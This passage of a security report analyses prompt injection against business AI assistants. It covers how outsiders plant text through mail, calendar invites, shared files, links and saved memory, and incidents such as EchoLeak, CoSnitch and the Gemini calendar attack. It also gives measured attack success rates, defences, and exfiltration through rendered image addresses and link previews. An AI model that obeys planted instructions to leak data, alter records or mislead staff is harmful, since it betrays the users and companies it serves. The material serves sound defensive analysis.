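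The number of paths doesn't measure how likely a theft is. Most of the 500 senders don't want to steal anything, and many of the 40,000 items would be worthless to them. A theft also depends on events whose likelihood the count doesn't measure: a hostile sender has to plant instructions, retrieval has to select the message, the model has to obey it, and the data has to get out.

The paths are also not independent. A single planted email accounts for 40,000 of the 20 million paths, and if the model doesn't follow the instructions in that email, all 40,000 fail. The formula in the earlier example of the restructuring plan doesn't fit this case, because it treated each employee's chance of finding the plan as separate. With a chance of one in a million for each path, it would make a theft almost certain. Suppose one sender is hostile, his email enters the session, and the model follows the instructions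 in such emails once in a hundred attempts. If the exit works, his chance of getting the rival's quote is 1%, whether the session contains 40,000 items or 200, as long as the quote is among them.

Smaller counts are still useful because they limit what a successful attacker can take, but only a count of zero gives a definite answer. Miller and Shapiro point out that an analysis of permissions can give a reliable "no" or a "maybe", and the same is true of the reach condition. With no exit channel, the answer is "no" for every sender and every item, however easily the model obeys planted text.

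That "no" is only as reliable as the company's list of ways data can leave. Willison thinks a tool can send data out in almost limitless ways. Miller and Shapiro's analysis also excludes covert channels, which carry information through side effects that nobody designed for communication.

### Changing records without an exit

To alter a record, an attacker needs the assistant to read something he has written and to be able to change the record in the same session. He doesn't need an exit channel. Hardy's customer caused Tymshare to lose its billing records, although the compiler sent him none of them.

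Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows for this. The company advises developers to let an unsupervised agent have no more than two of three properties within a session. The first two resemble Willison's, but the third is the ability to "change state or communicate externally". An agent that can edit a supplier's bank details has the third property even if it can't send messages.

If the assistant in the invented company could also change 3,000 records, there would still be 500 × 3,000, or 1.5 million, paths for altering records after every exit was removed. A supplier could also distort the assistant's answer, for instance by getting it to leave a rival's lower price out of the buyer's summary. This would need neither an exit nor permission to change records, though Meta counts misinformation in an answer among the less serious results of prompt injection.

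Altering a record can also let data leave through another system. In an example by Kale, a user asks an agent to summarise a PDF that contains hidden instructions. The agent changes a customer's email address to one the attacker controls, then triggers a password reset. The company's ordinary account system sends the reset message to the attacker, even if the agent has no tool for sending mail.

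## How an outsider's text reaches the assistant

To meet the reach condition, an outsider must first be able to write something the assistant reads. For the buyer's assistant, such outsiders include anyone who knows her email address or can publish a web page she might ask it to summarise.

Planted text has no effect until it enters the assistant's context, and an email can sit in a mailbox for years without the assistant opening it. An attacker therefore needs both a place to write and an event that makes the assistant read the text.

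### Where outsiders can write

The main entry points differ in both respects.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | What brings the text into the context |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Anyone who has the address | The user asks about her mail, or a search for something else selects the message |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who has the address, if the calendar accepts outside invitations | The user asks about her schedule |
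| Shared documents | Anyone who can share a file with an employee, or whose file an employee downloads | The user asks about the file, or a search selects it |
| Customer forms and tickets | Any customer, and often any visitor | An employee opens the case, or an agent processes it automatically |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or alter a page | The user asks for a summary, or the assistant searches the web |
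| Links that fill in a request | Anyone who can send the user a link | The user clicks the link |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text led the assistant to save a note | The user starts a new conversation |

Some models process images and sound as well as text, and Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that any kind of content a model accepts can carry instructions. They also note that one planted source can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it. A file on a shared site could influence answers across the purchasing department, whereas an email to the buyer reaches one mailbox.

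Attackers may be able to exploit a single flaw through several of these routes. GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, let them plant instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email, according to The Hacker News, a security news site. A company that had blocked outside invitations would still have been exposed through shared documents and email.

### Ordinary business content

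At the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Zenity, Bargury's company, demonstrated attacks on assistants from several vendors. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* describes how each attack began with material that a business handles every day.

In one attack, Zenity shared a file with a target whose ChatGPT account was connected to Google Drive. Sharing the file required only the target's email address. When the target asked ChatGPT to process the file, ChatGPT searched the Drive for API keys, which programs use to sign in to other services, and sent them to the attacker.

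Another attack used a planted ticket in Jira, a ticketing system, to make the AI coding tool Cursor collect credentials and send them out. Some companies' email systems automatically open a Jira ticket for each incoming message, so a stranger who emails a support address can get text to a programmer's assistant. Zenity found hundreds of such set-ups.

Customer service systems are designed to accept messages from strangers. Zenity planted a support case that led Salesforce's Einstein assistant to change the email address on every customer case, which would route customers' messages through the attacker's server. Zenity also took a complete customer database from an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. It found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that strangers can reach over the internet, but this is not a count of successful attacks.

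Zenity said that the ChatGPT and Copilot Studio flaws had been patched and that the other vendors had declined to fix theirs. But Salesforce told SecurityWeek it had fixed its flaw on 11 July 2025, and Google said it had recently deployed defences against this type of attack on Gemini. Google also said that the research mostly involved hypothetical attacks and that real attackers rarely used the technique.

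More recent evidence shows that real attackers try this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign analysed by Barracuda, an email security company. Each email combined a conventional trap for the human reader, a password-protected attachment, with hidden instructions for an AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant's inbox summary might present it as genuine or urgent and send her back to it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and we do not know how many assistants have followed such instructions.

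### How planted text wins a place in the context

When the buyer asks for a summary of this week's supplier mail, the assistant retrieves a hostile email if its date and sender match the request. Planted text is harder to get into an answer based on a search of the whole company's files, because it has to rank high enough among all the other passages to be retrieved.

A semantic index ranks each passage by how close its vector *p* is to the question's vector *q*. A common measure is cosine similarity:

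sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The software then gives the model the *k* passages with the highest scores. The model receives a planted passage if fewer than *k* others score higher.

Suppose the buyer asks which supplier has the best delivery record, and her assistant has room for five passages. The five best matches in the company's files score 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.66. If a supplier has planted a passage that scores 0.72, that passage takes fourth place and the one that scores 0.66 drops out.

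The supplier can't see these scores, but he can guess the question because purchasing departments ask it all the time. However, a paragraph about delivery records will score poorly when the buyer asks about parental leave, so the supplier has to predict what people will ask or plant many different texts.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works on systems that retrieve text before they answer, which researchers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The team chose a set of factual questions and a wrong answer to each, then added five planted texts per question to databases of millions of passages. One part of each text resembled the question, so that the search would find it, and the rest supported the wrong answer. The attack produced the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time, and 97% of the time in one test with about 2.7 million passages and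 Google's PaLM 2 model.

The size of the database offered little protection because a planted text competes only with passages on the same subject. But the test favoured the attacker. He had planted five passages for each question and the search returned five, so the model might receive only planted passages.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attack methods and seven defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions of those sets. The attacks did well on the standard sets but much worse on the expanded ones, and none of the defences was reliable. PoisonedRAG's 90% success rate is therefore probably too high for a company archive where a dozen genuine documents answer the same question, but it may be about right for a subject that only the attacker has written about.

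*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examined a commercial product, Copilot for Microsoft 365. The attacker in this study can add a document to the company's files, as a junior employee or contractor might. When the researchers placed a document with false sales information among genuine ones, Copilot repeated the false information in its answers. Copilot could also draw on a document after its deletion, because retrieval relied on a cached copy, so deleting a planted file may not end its influence at once. Microsoft has since replaced the model behind Copilot, so these results describe the 2024 product.

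The texts planted in PoisonedRAG contain false statements and don't need to include instructions, so a filter that searches for hidden commands would find none. Unlike in indirect prompt injection, the model uses the false data as its developers intended it to use retrieved data.

### A calendar invitation that waited for a question

If an assistant reads every item of a certain kind, such as calendar events, an attacker's text doesn't need to match the wording of the user's question. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) explains that Google's Gemini can read the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of a user's calendar events to answer questions about her day. To get his text into Gemini's context, an attacker only has to put it in an invitation for a date she is likely to ask about.

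Miggo, an application security firm, demonstrated this in January 2026. The Hacker News describes the path the data took:

1. The attacker sent the user an invitation with instructions in its description.
2. The invitation had no effect until she asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether she had any meetings on Tuesday.
3. Gemini read the planted description along with her other events.
4. Gemini wrote a summary of her private meetings into the description of a new calendar event, then gave her a harmless answer.
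5. In many corporate set-ups, the attacker could open the new event and read the summary.

This counts as a zero-click attack because the user did nothing except use her assistant normally. The stolen data also left through the calendar, so stopping Gemini from sending mail would not have prevented the theft.

In August 2025, the security firm SafeBreach showed that a calendar invitation could take control of Gemini's agents, and Google then added defences. Miggo's invitation worked despite those defences, according to Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026). Google has since fixed the flaw Miggo exploited. Such fixes change what Gemini does with an invitation but not who can send one, and most companies need their calendars to accept invitations from outside.

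### Links that supply the request

Some assistants accept a request as part of a web address, so a link can open the assistant with a question already filled in. If the assistant runs that request immediately, an attacker who wrote the link can effectively type a question into the victim's account without waiting for the victim to ask something.

The attacker's text then appears where the user's own request normally goes. Markers that distinguish the user's words from retrieved documents don't help, because they label the attacker's words as the user's. The text's search ranking doesn't matter either, and the attacker's main difficulty is getting somebody to click.

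Varonis, a data security company, disclosed three such flaws in Microsoft's assistants in 2026. Their names are easy to mix up, but they affected different customers.

| Flaw | Product and customers | Data within reach | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal, for consumers | Past conversations and details such as recent files and location | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, for organisations | Mail, meetings and indexed files that the user could open | June 2026 |
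| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal, for consumers, including those who connect other accounts | Past conversations, saved memory and connected mail, files and calendars | August 2026 |

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack that began with one click and continued even if the victim closed the Copilot tab. The attacker's server sent Copilot further requests based on each answer, so the attacker could decide what to ask for as he learned about the victim. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Companies that used Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected.

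Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which clicking a link makes Copilot search the employee's mailbox and send what it finds to the attacker's server. The link leads to a genuine Microsoft address, so an employee who checks the domain before clicking has no reason to be suspicious. The researchers demonstrated the theft of an email's subject line. Subject lines often include one-time sign-in codes, which an attacker could use to take over other accounts.

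Microsoft called SearchLeak critical, but it scored 6.5 out of 10, or "medium", on the standard CVSS scale. The Next Web says the score is lower because the attack requires a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The company found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

The third flaw was in Copilot Personal, and the United Nations University (UNU) treats it as a problem with a consumer product. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) says that the flaw takes data from enterprises, which it could do if an employee had connected an account that held work material, such as a Gmail inbox or a Google Drive. An IT department that manages only Microsoft 365 Copilot might not know about such a connection.

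CoSnitch scored 8.8, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. SearchLeak scored well below that, although it could reach company files without any extra connections. A company therefore can't rank these flaws by score alone and has to check which product its employees use and what they have connected to it. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no sign of real attacks.

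Other vendors' products have had this problem too. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a one-click attack on Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian. Rovo can read Atlassian's own products and connected services such as Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*. One link could therefore expose data that a company keeps with several suppliers. Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

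### How memory makes one reading last

Many assistants save notes about a user, such as her job title or preferred report layout, and load them into later conversations. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text that makes the assistant save a false fact or an instruction among these notes.

The effect of a prompt injection usually ends with the conversation, but an assistant may act on a poisoned memory weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT security company Conscia, makes this distinction in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*.

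CoSnitch included an attack of this kind, separate from the link. A user asked Copilot to summarise a web page that contained planted instructions. Copilot returned a plausible summary but also saved the attacker's text to its memory for that user. The text was then included in the context of every new conversation.

Copilot stored the note with the user's account, so changing her password, ending all her sessions and enrolling her laptop again, as is usual after an account is compromised, would not remove it. She had to open the memory settings and delete it herself. Varonis thinks most users never do this, and says that saving the note created no log entry that security software would flag.

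Memory also makes an attack harder to investigate. If an employee gets bad advice in October because of a page she summarised in July, the page may not appear anywhere in the October conversation, and the attacker may have since taken it down.

Brodt and colleagues treat poisoned memory and poisoned retrieval sources as two forms of a stage they call persistence. A planted file can mislead anyone with access to it, but only when a search selects it. A memory note like the one in CoSnitch affects only one user, but it doesn't have to match her question to take effect.

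Business products also have memory. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers flaws in both Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer version, and one part describes combining persistence with data theft. Microsoft has patched the flaws. Kasabji says that demonstrations of memory poisoning have so far come mainly from researchers, and that companies still have time to prepare.

### Misleading staff when no data leaves

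Some attackers want to get an employee to do something rather than to steal the company's data. In Zenity's demonstration, a user asked Gemini for a customer's bank account number and it gave her the attacker's. No data left the company, but if she had used the number for a payment, the money would have gone to the attacker.

Barracuda describes a similar attack by email. An invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as an urgent task in its summary. Criminals have sent false payment details for years, and employees have learned to look for an unfamiliar sender or odd wording. The summary may remove those warning signs because the request appears in the assistant's usual style, next to genuine tasks.

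Varonis used Copilot's memory to similar effect by saving a note that a software vulnerability posed no risk. An administrator who later asked Copilot whether to install the patch might have left the system exposed.

False information can also spread from one document to the next. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026), by the blogger Håkon Måløy, describes an attack on Copilot in Word. In his example, an employee downloads a market analysis containing hidden instructions from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. She gives it to Copilot as a source for a financial report. The instructions make Copilot change the company's own figures in the report and copy the same instructions into it. When a colleague uses her report as a source for another one, the attack repeats without the original file.

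Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft in March 2026. A new editing mode in April stopped his original attack, but he got a variant to work within days. Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5 on 14 July. He reproduced the attack the next day with the newer GPT-5.6, and when he published on 28 July, there was still no robust fix. The attack was a laboratory demonstration, and Måløy left its wording out of his disclosure.

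This kind of copying weakens any rule for trusting documents based on who wrote them. Måløy advises companies to treat outside documents as untrusted when using them with Copilot, which would have helped the first employee. But her colleague used only an internal report by someone he knew. He would have had to check the report's figures against the original accounts to catch the problem.

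## How often models obey planted instructions

The reach condition identifies the paths open to an attacker. Researchers stage attacks to measure how often a model obeys planted text. Against the most resistant models, these now succeed a few percent of the time or less, though the rate depends heavily on who writes the attacks and how many attempts they get.

### How a test works

The researchers give an agent a legitimate task and plant an instruction in something it has to read along the way. They decide beforehand what counts as success for the attacker, run the task many times, and calculate:

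attack success rate = successful attacks / attempted attacks

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a small experiment. Rashidi wrote 20 office scenarios, each requiring three tools, and planted text in the output of one tool. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in an action the agent took, not just in its answer. Rashidi also ran every scenario without the planted text, and the agent never took the harmful action.

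OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini obeyed the planted instruction in 12 of 20 runs when it came with the first tool's output, but in only 4 of 20 when it came with the second tool's output. The rate fell because in 13 of the second set of runs the model finished the task before it reached the instruction. When it did reach the instruction, it obeyed in 12 of 18 runs with the first tool and 4 of 7 with the second. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed, partly because it resisted and partly because it used its tools less. A low rate can therefore mean either that the model ignored the instruction or that it never read it.

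A test should also include tasks with no attack, since an agent that refuses everything would otherwise score perfectly. *CodeIPI*, the UK AI Security Institute's test for coding agents, has 35 tasks with planted instructions and 10 without. The agent works in a sealed environment that contains a dummy secret, so the testers can detect a theft without risking real data.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

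The easiest test to run uses a fixed list of planted texts. Every model faces the same attacks, so the results are easy to compare. But developers can train their models on a public list, and a real attacker will change a text that fails. In an adaptive test, the attacker, or another model he uses, rewrites the text after each failure and tailors it to the defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that adaptive attackers can get past defences that look strong against fixed attacks. Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests create a false sense of security. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports results for non-adaptive attacks separately.

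Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, ran a small laboratory study of six older or smaller models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The agent held a dummy secret and read a web page that the attacker controlled. GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials of ten overt types of attack. When the researchers presented the same theft in different words, some versions worked every time. But 13 new pages written around other ideas all failed in 130 trials, so rewording a working attack was much easier than inventing a new one.

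Competitions bring in more inventive attackers. The Decoder reported that in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents in a contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. More than 62,000 of the attacks succeeded, or about 3.4%. Zou reports a success rate of 100% for the same agents, because that figure is the share of agents that failed at least once, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

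### Results by model

Rall and colleagues compared models in October 2025 using a single scenario, in which a web page contained instructions for an agent to steal a project secret. The attack worked in 72.4% of its variants on xAI's Grok 4 and in none on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The attack worked in 28.3% of variants on the Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but in only 8.2% on the one with 32.8 billion. With Hermes 4, the larger model did better than the smaller one. The team tried each variant only once, so an attacker who made repeated attempts might have succeeded more often.

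Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, includes results on a Gray Swan benchmark for several companies' models. Schneier (2026) quotes most of them in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Gray Swan now also runs a public tracker, which iAfrica describes in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Both sets of figures give the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts.

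| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% | Schneier |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% | Schneier |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% | iAfrica |
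| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The two sets of results may come from different attacks, so the gap between Opus 5 and the Gemini models means little, but the gap between any of them and Nemotron is too large to explain that way. A company that chooses its assistant's model by price could end up with one that almost always follows a planted instruction within 15 attempts.

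Anthropic's card covers its own model as well as competitors' models, which is a reason for caution, although the benchmark came from Gray Swan. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is more independent. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, and says it pays for these public evaluations itself.

OpenAI's newer models appear to do better than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes its figure from OpenAI's own results of 7 October, and the score implies that about 3% of indirect attacks got through. It comes from a different test, so it can't go in the table. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used tests, meaning that they scored too well for the tests to reveal much. That is hard to read as good news, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed a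 fifth of the time in Gray Swan's testing.

The same model can also score very differently on different kinds of work. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment but succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts when the model operated a computer through the screen. It also reported that an adaptive attack tool succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a later coding test of Opus 4.8. The newer model isn't necessarily weaker, since the attacks may have improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios.

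The buyer's assistant spends most of the day reading mail and comparing quotes, not writing software or operating a browser. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests longer business tasks of this sort, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and the company claims successful attacks on the leading models of every provider. PromptArmor sells AI security, so the claim needs independent checking, but its tasks are closer to the ones most organisations would want tested.

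### When the attacker can try again

An outsider can send more than one email. The formula from the restructuring plan example, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds, where *p* is now the success rate of a single attempt.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Willison makes roughly this argument in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, where he calls 99% a failing grade in application security because an attacker will find the remaining 1%.

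Actual tests show a slower rise. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Success at one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Test found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

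The likely reason is that *p* is an average over scenarios that differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each scenario the attacker has succeeded in only 43% of them, because repetition doesn't help in the half where attacks never succeed. The formula overstates the result whenever the chance of success varies between scenarios.

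Independence can also fail in the attacker's favour, if he changes the wording after a failure. Rahman and Kim rewrote one successful attack in five ways and ran each version ten times on GPT-4o. A version chosen at random worked 52% of the time. Trying two different versions succeeded 82% of the time and trying three succeeded 96%, compared with the 77% and 89% that the formula predicts. These averages fit a set in which two versions always worked, one worked in six runs out of ten and two never did. With such a set, an attacker who started with a version that never worked would gain nothing by repeating it, but would usually succeed by switching to another.

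A real attacker may not know that his email failed, or why. But he can buy the same assistant and practise on his own account until something works. He can also send one text to 100 companies. If they all use the same model with the same settings, a text that works on one assistant may work on most of the others.

### No successes in 720 attempts

The best result so far comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and published in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In auto mode, a separate automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, so the user doesn't have to approve each step.

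Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft or financial fraud. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding agent Codex with a similar automatic review, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

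That wording doesn't make clear whether the three Claude models shared the 720 attempts or faced 720 each, but the other percentages suggest 720 each. Without the automatic review, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.03% of the time, which matches 137 out of 720 but no whole number out of 240. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* also describes the result for Opus 5 alone as 72 scenarios run ten times each.

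Zero successes don't prove a rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all 720 attempts were independent, the bound would be about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same planted text, and Rahman and Kim's results suggest that a given text often works nearly every time or not at all. If the ten runs always ended alike, Trajectory Labs would have only 72 independent results for each model, and the bound would be about 4%. The true bound is probably between the two. An attacker with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time if the success rate were 0.4%, and almost certainly if it were 4%.

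Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, then used them on other models. None of the 720 attempts used an attack tuned on Opus 5 in auto mode, which would give an attacker an advantage. I would give this limitation more weight than the difference between 0.4% and 4%.

The test also can't show that auto mode stopped prompt injection. With its check switched off, the Claude models failed in an average of 0.09% of attempts, which is consistent with 2 out of 2,160, so there were almost no successful attacks for the check to prevent. The benefit is easier to see in Codex, where automatic review cut successful attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of that review, and that Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools, without the protections that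 either company builds into its browser products.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) writes that he would love to believe the result but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against a project whose ordinary-looking setup instructions install a malicious software package. He had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026 and hoped to be wrong. He prefers to keep harmful tools and valuable data out of the agent's reach.

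Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Opus 5 in auto mode to execute malicious code in three or four out of five runs, depending on the set-up. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) accepts that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an outsider's instructions.

### What training changes

To train a model to put the user's request first, developers usually attack it with automated tools, collect the attacks that work, and retrain it on them. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, to do this on a larger scale.

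Training a model on more attacks doesn't always protect it better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two attack tools on Qwen3-4B, a small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a separate copy of the model on each set, then tested both copies with new attacks on 40 tasks chosen for being vulnerable. At worst, the copy trained on the larger set failed on 19 tasks and the other copy failed on 11.

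Chance could explain a gap of that size in a single comparison, but the same pattern appeared in three of the team's four set-ups. The researchers think the tools mostly reworded a few tricks, so the model saw thousands of examples but few new techniques. Their method rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, fixed attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who rewrote their texts about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks.

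Training can also make an agent give up whenever something looks suspicious, which would leave the buyer without her summary. This method avoided that, and the retrained Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 61.86% it finished before retraining.

### What filters change

Filters are separate programs that look for attacks, either in the content an assistant reads or in the actions it is about to take. In the coding test of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's added safeguards reduced the success rate of single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%. They helped less against persistent attackers in the computer-use test of Opus 4.6, where the success rate after 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%.

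Filters that discard suspicious content can also remove information the user needs, such as the delivery date in a supplier's email that contains one planted sentence. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks of one type than the researchers' own method did, but the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. Claude Code's content filter keeps the text and adds a warning to the model's context. This preserves the delivery date but depends on the model following the warning.

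Checking actions avoids the need to recognise hostile text. Anthropic says its action check works the same way whether an attacker or the model's own mistake caused the action. One of its examples is an agent that starts deleting shared work after a vague request to tidy up. But many harmful actions look ordinary. Sending a price to a supplier is part of a buyer's job, so a check needs information about which prices may go to which suppliers.

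Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks during a two-week pilot. Anthropic then improved it and had Apollo test it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Since Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, the miss rate in everyday use may be quite different.

### What approval prompts change

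Many agents ask users for permission before they act. This protects users only if they read the request and can tell when to refuse it. Evidence from Claude Code, where users approve 97% of permission prompts, suggests that people soon stop reading them. Users do pay attention to larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

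Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have helped very little. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, but testers refused only 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed. Neither would have stopped the other 110, about one in ten of the total. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it let 11% of the commands through.

Anthropic ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default, so it had a stake in the outcome. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a mistake would do them no harm, and they might have been more careful with their own files. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and a competent attacker would choose something less obvious. The results concern software developers reading commands, and the study didn't test planted instructions. A buyer who sees "Send this reply to the supplier?"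 for the fortieth time that day has even less information to judge by, unless the prompt also shows her that the reply contains a rival's quote.

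## How data leaves through the assistant

Suppose the buyer's assistant has followed the supplier's planted instructions and found the rival's quote. The supplier still can't read it, because it has not left the buyer's company. The supplier needs an exit channel, meaning any route by which data the assistant has read can reach an outsider.

Data can leave through an assistant that cannot send email, the route most companies would think of first. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let data out even though Copilot could not send mail on its own at the time. Copilot only had to answer a question, because a program that displays an answer may also contact outside servers.

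### Why displaying an answer can send data

A web page that shows a picture usually contains only the picture's address. The browser requests the picture from the server at that address, then displays it. The first part of the address identifies the server, and the rest can be almost any text. The server receives this text with the request and normally logs it.

Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, a simple formatting notation that lets the model add a picture by writing its address. Planted instructions can lead the model to add a picture whose address is on the supplier's server and ends with the rival's price. The buyer's browser requests that address when it displays the answer, and the supplier can then read the price in his server log. The server doesn't have to return a picture, so the buyer may see only a broken image.

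A link can carry the same text, but normally only if she clicks it. Automatic previews remove that protection because the software contacts the linked page before anyone clicks. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested agents that preview web addresses this way in a laboratory set-up that ran entirely on local machines. Planted text made the agent send an unwanted request in about 89% of runs, while its answer to the user looked harmless. Safety checks that examined only the answer missed 95% of the successful attacks.

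The same study also tested splitting the stolen data across several requests, which can defeat a check that looks at each request separately. Splitting the data made the theft much less reliable, reducing one measure of leakage by 73%. Monitoring network traffic worked better than reading the assistant's answers and raised no false alarms in the runs without an attack. A real company should expect some false alarms, because its traffic is much busier than a laboratory's.

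Images and previews are only two of the exits, and different programs send the data in each case.

| Exit channel | What sends the request | When the data leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The user's browser or office program | When the answer appears |
| Link in an answer | The user's browser | When the user clicks |
| Link preview | The chat program or the agent | When it prepares the preview |
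| Link in a saved file | A background service that processes files | Possibly after the conversation has ended |
| Message from the agent | The mail system, or the program that displays the message | When the agent sends it or someone opens it |
| Web search or page fetch | The assistant's tool | During the task |
| Program code | The computer that runs the code | During the task or after it |

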